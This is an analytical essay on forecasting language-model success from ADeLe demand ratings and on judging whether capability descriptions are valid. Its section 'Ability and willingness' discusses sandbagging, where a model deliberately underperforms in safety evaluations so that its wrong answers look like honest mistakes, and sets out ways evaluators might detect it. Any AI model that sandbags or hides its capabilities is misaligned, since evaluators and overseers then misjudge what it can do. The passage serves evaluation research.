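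The supplement appears to swap the labels of the two tables with these comparisons. The table labelled as new benchmarks gives ADeLe's result as 0.811, which is its result for new tasks, while the one labelled as new tasks gives 0.747, its result for new benchmarks. Every alternative also has a lower AUROC in the table labelled as new tasks, as you would expect if that table covers new benchmarks, the harder split. Under the printed labels, Bloom's taxonomy plus a difficulty rating would match the full ADeLe set on new benchmarks, at 0.748, but correcting the labels lowers its result there to 0.706.

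### How much many scales add to one number

The single difficulty rating is GPT-4o's unaided judgement. A version with a written rubric did worse, at 0.660. Given 100 pairs of a passed and a failed item from new benchmarks, the unaided rating would correctly order about 70, and the full set of ratings about 75. On random items, the figures are 73 and 84. The extra scales therefore add about 11 correctly ordered pairs in 100 when the benchmarks are familiar, and about five when they are new.

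The five are unevenly distributed. The next table gives simple averages of the AUROCs on new benchmarks, separately for the nine ordinary models and the six reasoning models.

| Predictor | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings, random forest | 0.768 | 0.702 |
| All 19 ratings, logistic regression | 0.762 | 0.646 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.740 | 0.704 |
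| One difficulty rating | 0.685 | 0.687 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.686 | 0.678 |

The full set of ratings is clearly better than a single rating for ordinary models, but it is ahead by only 0.015 for reasoning models. For two of the reasoning models, the distilled 14B and 32B models, the single rating is slightly better. With only 20 benchmarks, and no margins of error in the tables, a difference of 0.015 could easily be due to chance.

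Atypicality, volume and unguessability also help prediction only for ordinary models. The test settings may be partly responsible. Ordinary models could write at most 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 for reasoning models. If the limit cut off their longer answers, volume would predict failure for a reason unrelated to ability. Rerunning the ordinary models with a higher limit could test this.

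On new benchmarks, calibration is the better reason to use many scales. Across all 15 models, the ECE was 0.038 with the full set and 0.090 with the single rating. That improvement would help a company estimate how many of its new requests a model will get wrong, even if the ranking barely changes.

### The claim of 88% accuracy

In 2025, Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* reported that the system predicted the performance of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B with approximately 88% accuracy. After the *Nature* paper appeared, Microsoft repeated the figure and applied it to new tasks. The figure almost certainly comes from the preprint's AUROC, which was 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for the Llama model, rather than from the percentage of forecasts that were correct.

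Those AUROCs are for randomly held-out items. On new tasks they were 0.852 and 0.843, and on new benchmarks 0.826 and 0.818. The forecasts came from random forests that never used the models' ability profiles, although Microsoft attributes them to a comparison between a model's profile and the task's demands.

The actual accuracy on random items can be estimated from a chart in the supplement that shows how many forecasts fell in each tenth of the scale. For GPT-4o, 5,615 of the 16,108 forecasts were above 0.9 and 469 were below 0.1. Because the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated, about 95% of the items in the top group should be passes and about 95% of those in the bottom group should be failures. If every forecast above 0.5 counts as a predicted pass, adding up all ten groups gives an accuracy of about 83%, compared with 71% for always forecasting a pass.

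Always forecasting that o1 will pass is right 84% of the time, but has an AUROC of only 0.5. The same calculation puts the forest's accuracy for o1 at about 86%, so training on thousands of ratings and results improved accuracy by roughly two percentage points. The forest was good at picking out riskier items, with an AUROC of 0.853. But it rarely gave even these items less than a 50% chance of success, so few of its yes-or-no predictions differed from always forecasting a pass.

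### Newer models and other items

All 15 subject models are old by late 2026. The method may well work for current models, but the published AUROCs don't show how well. A stronger model would leave fewer failures to learn from, and those failures would be less informative because a larger share could be grading errors. In the researchers' check, 2% of the grades were wrong, which would be about 320 items in the whole collection. o1 failed about 2,500 items, so such errors are a minor problem for it. If a newer model failed only 5%, or about 800 items, wrong grades could account for a large share of its apparent failures.

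The coding study by Ge and colleagues found the same pattern for agents, with much worse forecasts on new benchmarks. That test excluded any agent whose language model or scaffold was missing from the training data, so it does not cover newly released systems. The study supports the general approach but provides little evidence about ADeLe's 18 scales.

Other researchers have reused the scales for different purposes. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) applies the rubrics to public test items with known human success rates. It then uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would solve each item, and converts that share into a difficulty level. This could tie ADeLe's levels more closely to human pass rates. It would probably change a forest's forecasts very little, because stretching or squeezing a scale leaves the items in the same order.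 *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe in a study of propensities, which are how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

A direct replication would train the forests on current models and test them on benchmarks from sources outside the original nine. It should include the single difficulty rating as a baseline, since for reasoning models that rating predicted almost as well as the full set.

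## Judging whether a capability description is adequate

A capability description is a claim about which demands a model can meet and how reliably. Together with a rule for comparing abilities and demands, it implies a probability of success on any task whose demands someone can rate, including tasks the model has never attempted. If the model's results on such tasks match these probabilities, they support the description, because they could have contradicted it. If the results differ from the probabilities by more than chance can explain, the description may be wrong or incomplete.

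Suppose a profile implies a 90% chance of success on each of 50 new tasks, and the model passes only 20. Bad luck can't explain a gap that large, but the profile may not be at fault. The comparison also depended on the task ratings, the formula that turned abilities and demands into a probability, and the grading of the answers. As the physicist Pierre Duhem argued about experiments in 1906, a failed prediction shows that some assumption behind it is false, but not which one.

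### When forecasts fail

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Run the model several times on each item | Different items fail each time, and the pass rates over many runs match the forecasts |
| Wrong grading | Ask people to regrade a random sample of passes and failures | Many of the surprising results disappear |
| Bad ratings | Ask a second rater, who hasn't seen the results, to rate the items | The forecasts improve with the new ratings |
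| A poor formula | Train a flexible predictor on the same ratings | It forecasts new benchmarks well where the formula does not |
| A wrong ability estimate | Estimate the ability again from fresh results | The forecasts improve for all kinds of item |
| A missing demand | Look for what the remaining failures have in common | The model keeps failing one kind of item while passing others with the same ratings |

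A single item rarely shows whether a capability description is adequate. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4o failed a question about which post the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. People and GPT-4o had both rated the question's highest demand at level 3, so the failure was unexpected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some other demand may have been close to the model's limit. But the passage printed with the question doesn't give the order in which Kallas held his national posts, so the question may be flawed.

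Another example is a physics question about a ball rolling inside a cone. People rated its demand for "calibrating knowns and unknowns" at 2, and GPT-4o rated it at 4. GPT-4o then failed the question, which if anything favours its own higher rating. Zhou and colleagues count such cases as rating errors by GPT-4o, apparently because they mixed up who had given the higher rating. The question also requires physics, so one failure is weak evidence about a single demand.

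Zhou and colleagues took the 900 ratings that people had checked, grouped them by the human rating and GPT-4o's rating, and counted GPT-4o's passes and failures in each group. If both raters put a group of items at level 3 and the model passes half of them, disagreement about the ratings can't explain the mixed results, and the model's ability is probably close to 3. If people rate the items 2 and GPT-4o rates them 4, mixed results could come from either the ratings or the model. Most items fell in groups where the raters roughly agreed, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that the unpredictability comes mainly from the model being tested. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because both raters can make the same mistake, and neither can rate a demand that has no rubric.

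The formula used to predict success from the ratings can greatly affect how good the predictions are. For o1 on new benchmarks, replacing the random forest with a logistic regression lowered the AUROC from 0.710 to 0.607. Someone who had tried only the regression might have attributed the weaker predictions to the ratings instead of the formula.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish unpredictability that better ratings or extra levels could reduce from unpredictability they call irreducible. They count memorised items and grading errors as irreducible, but in practice people can reduce both. A better grader would correct the grades, and a developer with access to the training data could often tell which items the model had memorised. It is more useful to ask how much forecast error each check removes.

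These checks also make it easy to defend a favourite description, because a researcher can nearly always find a rating to dispute. Researchers should therefore write down any correction and then test it on new tasks.

### When forecasts succeed

A forecast can also be right for reasons that have little to do with the stated abilities. Forecasts based only on atypicality, volume and unguessability, which don't describe skills, reached an AUROC of 0.741 for GPT-4o on new benchmarks. To see what the other ratings add, a researcher can compare forecasts among items with the same number of answer options and a similar length.

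The trained forest's accuracy can't show that the rating scales are named correctly. If someone swapped the labels "logical reasoning" and "social cognition" on the columns of ratings before training, the forest would make exactly the same forecasts, because it uses only the numbers. The names have to be justified by the rubrics and by evidence that raters apply them correctly.

Because the forests didn't use the ability profiles, their success is only indirect evidence for the profiles. A direct test would be to estimate a model's profile on some benchmarks and fix the formula before forecasting the model's results on others.

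### The case for requiring more than prediction

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the quality, or construct, that it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence for this in language-model benchmarks. Content validity means the tasks cover all the important aspects of the construct. Convergent validity means the results agree with those of tests for similar constructs, and discriminant validity means they agree less with those of tests for unrelated ones.

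Benchmark designers often provide none of this evidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and the designers of slightly less than half reported no validation. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests 56 AI benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity.

Demand ratings can help check content validity. Zhou and colleagues rated twelve well-known "reasoning" benchmarks and found that many contain few items with high reasoning demands, so these benchmarks can't separate strong reasoners from very strong ones. The benchmarks' designers often made items harder in ways that have little to do with reasoning.

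None of this evidence would establish validity under the causal account that the psychologist Denny Borsboom put forward in 2004. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, explains that this account requires the construct to exist and differences in it to cause the differences in test results. On this view, accurate prediction may be necessary for validity, but it is not sufficient.

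A capability score can predict success without measuring what causes it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it. A "reasoning" score might predict success only because it correlates with something else, such as how often similar questions appeared in the training data. The predictions would then be accurate until a developer changed the training data, which is when people would most want to rely on them.

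Kearns (2026) gives a possible example in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis that analyses the results of 4,395 models on subtasks of BIG-Bench-Hard. In a standard factor analysis, a single factor accounted for 72% of the explained variation and looked like a general ability. But models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, and Kearns concludes that it mostly reflects model size. That would undermine an earlier study that found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability".

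A factor that correlates with model size may measure general ability or only size, because a measure of general ability would also rise with size if larger models have more of it. A researcher could test this by comparing models of the same size that differ in their training. If the factor still predicts which of them does better on new tasks, it measures more than size.

Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns tests this by leaving out one of 19 subtasks at a time when estimating the capabilities, then using the estimates to predict scores on that subtask. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. The evidence for the new model is weaker than these averages suggest, because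 the difference from the earlier method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. The test also used some AI models' scores on each left-out subtask to learn how the capabilities relate to it, so the subtask wasn't entirely new. Kearns says the results can't establish causation.

Experiments could test whether a profile correctly identifies why a model fails. If it attributes some failures to missing knowledge, supplying that knowledge should fix those failures but not others. Huang and colleagues did something like this in their planning study when they gave a model a list of reachable facts, although only one task improved clearly. Researchers could also alter the parts of a network that they believe carry a capability. Freiesleben points out that this kind of work has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or a particular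 landmark, and nothing as broad as reasoning. If validity required a known cause, hardly any claim about a language model's capabilities would be valid today.

Freiesleben therefore prefers an older account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of relations to other constructs and to observable results. "Reasoning" would be whatever has the expected relations to solving syllogisms, continuing number sequences, memory and so on. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms are precise enough for such a network to pick out exactly one thing. Freiesleben replies that researchers can build a much richer network for language models, because they can give a model thousands of tests, while psychologists can give one person only a few.

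### Why unlike tasks are a stronger test

A wrong capability description can easily predict results on tasks like those used to build it, but it can predict results on different tasks only if its errors happen not to affect those predictions.

The most useful tasks for comparing capability descriptions are those for which plausible descriptions give different predictions. Suppose a model is described as strong in mathematics and weak in law, while a rival description credits it only with good general ability. The first implies a 90% chance of success on each of 20 new mathematics tasks, and the second implies 50%. If the model passes 18, that result is about 1,600 times as likely under the first description as under the second. If both had implied 90%, the result would not favour either, however new the tasks were.

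This answers the causal objection well but incompletely, because someone has to think of the rival descriptions, and two different descriptions may imply the same forecasts on every available task. Only an experiment that changes the model or the task could then distinguish them. The difference matters to a developer who wants to know how retraining will affect the model, but a company deciding which tasks to give an unchanged model can ignore it.

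Whether a description is adequate thus depends partly on its use. This is close to a third account of validity, from the psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, who ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning is, but that matters less to someone who only needs to decide whether to rely on a forecast.

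### A procedure

1. Decide how accurate the forecasts must be before looking at any results. The answer depends on what a mistake would cost. If a use requires an error rate below 1%, about 300 independent tasks without a single failure are needed to support that claim with 95% confidence.
2. Compare the forecasts with the model's average score. On a familiar benchmark, use its average on that benchmark. A profile that can't beat this adds nothing to a leaderboard.
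3. Compare them with forecasts from a single difficulty rating, using the same rater and the same training data. If the profile does no better, there is no evidence that its separate abilities are useful for forecasting.
4. Test on benchmarks from new sources, and report the results within each one as well as overall. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole benchmarks, because for this purpose 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks are closer to 20 tests than to 16,000.
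5. Estimate the noise ceiling from repeated runs. If the average score has a Brier score of 0.20, the profile has 0.14 and the best achievable score is 0.08, the profile has removed half of the avoidable error.
6. Repeat the test on models released later, without changing the rubrics or the formula. New models need new ability estimates, which should come from different benchmarks than the ones in the test.

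A description can pass some of these tests and fail others. If it predicts better than the average score but no better than the single difficulty rating, its forecasts may still be useful, but the researcher has no grounds for explaining them with 18 abilities. If it predicts well only on familiar benchmarks, people should use it only for similar tasks.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company wants a model to fill in customs forms. An undetected mistake costs $100, and having a person check a form costs $11 and catches every mistake, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above 11%. The company plans to skip the check whenever the forecast chance of success is at least 90%, since the expected loss would be at most $10 per form.

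The first test uses 200 new forms with forecasts of 0.9 or higher. The model gets 168 right, or 84%, but the forecasts implied at least 180. If the true chance were 0.9 for every form and the results were independent, a result this low would occur about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the pass rate is about 78% to 88%.

Each unchecked form costs $16 on average at the observed rate, and slightly more than $11 even at the top of the interval. The company should therefore check these forms, and the description is inadequate for this use.

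Before concluding that the ability estimates are wrong, the company should check the 32 failures for grading errors. If six of them are correct answers that the grader rejected, the pass rate rises to 87%, and chance alone would give a result this low about 10% of the time. Correcting only the failures can only raise the pass rate, so the company also has to regrade a sample of the 168 passes, which may include wrong answers that the grader accepted. If the rate stays near 87%, there is too little data to decide, and the company needs to test more forms.

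The company could also treat future forecasts of 0.9 as 0.84. This may well work, but the company would need to test it separately on new forms.

The same description may be good enough for another use. If the model gets only half of all other forms right, the forecasts still identify a much safer group, so a company with too few staff to check every form could use them to decide which to check first.

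### Ability and willingness

A company usually wants to know what a model *will* do, but a safety evaluation is often meant to find out what it *could* do, such as help someone make a weapon. Pass-fail results are more direct evidence of what a model will do, because a model can fail a task it is able to do.

Weak prompting is the simplest reason a model may score below its capability. The instructions may be unclear, or the model may lack a tool or the time it needs. Evaluators can try better prompts, add tools, allow more attempts and report the best result. That result is still only a lower limit on the model's capability, since someone else may find a better prompt.

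Refusal is easy to detect if the grader records it separately. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly. A grader that counts refusals as failures scores the model at 36%. An assessor trained on these results could forecast a 36% pass rate on similar questions and be perfectly calibrated. But someone who removed the refusals might get a pass rate closer to 90%, if the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

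Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is much harder to detect because the model's wrong answers look like honest mistakes. Demand ratings could provide a clue. If a model passes 90% of harmless chemistry questions at level 4 but only 40% of weapons-related questions with the same ratings, it may be sandbagging, but the weapons-related questions may also require specialised knowledge that the rubric doesn't distinguish. If the model underperforms to the same degree on everything, the ratings won't show any mismatch.

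In another check, evaluators train a copy of the model on a few correct answers and then test it on other questions. If its score rises far more than learning from those examples could explain, the original model probably already had the ability.

Accurate forecasts don't rule out underperformance. If a model underperforms in the same way every time, an assessor will learn the pattern and predict its results easily. A safety evaluator should therefore treat repeated passes on questions that the model can't have guessed or memorised as strong evidence of ability, but treat failures as weak evidence of inability until the evaluator has made a serious effort to rule out other explanations.

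### Adding tendencies to abilities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tries to measure a model's propensities, or behavioural tendencies, on the same kind of scale as its abilities. More ability should never reduce the chance of success, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. In one example, a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but an overly cautious model would choose the first and a reckless one would choose the third.

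Each item therefore has a band of suitable tendencies, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*. For a model with tendency θ, the chance of success is

$$p=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u-\theta)\big).$$

The study sets the steepness *a* and the multiplier *A* so that the chance of success is 100% in the middle of the band and about 50% at either end. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With the study's formula and a basic steepness of 1, the chance is 100% at −1, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3. Certain success in the middle is realistic only for easy items, so the researchers wrote items that hardly test ability.

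The researchers measured four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism" (answering questions beyond one's knowledge). Each had about 250 multiple-choice items, and GPT-4.1 rated the bands. The researchers then used prompts to push twelve models towards one extreme or the other. The measured tendency usually followed the prompts closely, with exceptions such as GPT-4o's introversion, which followed them only loosely. Some models had marked tendencies without any prompting. Llama 3.2, for instance, was strongly risk-seeking.

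Next, the researchers tested whether ratings of these tendencies improved forecasts. They trained random forests on the 18 ADeLe demand levels, with and without the new ratings. The first test had 360 questions about a passage of text, half of which couldn't be answered from the passage. Models prompted to be very cautious might withhold correct answers, and those prompted to be overconfident might make answers up. Adding either one new rating or all four raised the average AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.69.

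The second test used six ADeLe benchmarks that were not designed with these tendencies in mind. The extra ratings made almost no difference on random items, with an average gain of 0.0015. On held-out benchmarks, where forecasts are weakest, the gain was 0.019, and ten of the twelve models improved (p = 0.007). This improvement is small but useful. It may be less certain than the p-value suggests, because all twelve models answered the same six benchmarks.

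The improvement may also have little to do with the models' tendencies, because the forests received ratings of the *items*, not each model's measured tendency. A rating for ultracrepidarianism may help to identify unanswerable questions, which could be harder for other reasons. A better test would use one predictor for all the models and check whether adding each model's measured tendency improves the forecasts.

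The study shows that researchers can often detect a tendency they induced themselves with a prompt, but it doesn't measure refusal or sandbagging. Detecting a tendency that a model hides is a different problem, because the model could also give misleading answers to the items meant to reveal it.

### Models beyond the top of the scale

A capability description should also state its limits. If a model passes 300 items in a row at the highest level tested, its failure rate on similar items is probably below 1%, but it may still fail often on harder ones.

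The breadth of ADeLe's 5+ level also makes forecasts unreliable there. Suppose a model passes 98% of the graduate questions at that level and 5% of the research problems. It would pass 89% of a test made up of nine-tenths graduate questions and one-tenth research problems, but only 14% of a test with those proportions reversed. The items in both tests have the same rating, so no forecast based on that rating alone can be right for both. At the top of the scale, the ability estimate depends on the mix of items, as a benchmark average does.

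The obvious solution is to add higher levels, as Zhou and colleagues propose. But researchers would need tasks hard enough for the best models to fail, and raters who can tell a level-7 task from a level-8 one. They would also need more reliable grading, since a nearly perfect model fails so rarely that grading errors can make up much of its recorded failures. Zhou and colleagues expect better models to improve both the ratings and the grading. This is plausible, but the models being tested will improve too.

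Until such levels exist, a researcher should report the ability as "above 5", not as a number found by extending the curve. Forecasts for tasks at the top level should come from the model's results on closely similar tasks, or carry a warning that the scale doesn't cover them. This matters especially in safety evaluations, because when a model passes every available test of a dangerous skill, evaluators can't tell how far the skill extends beyond those tests.
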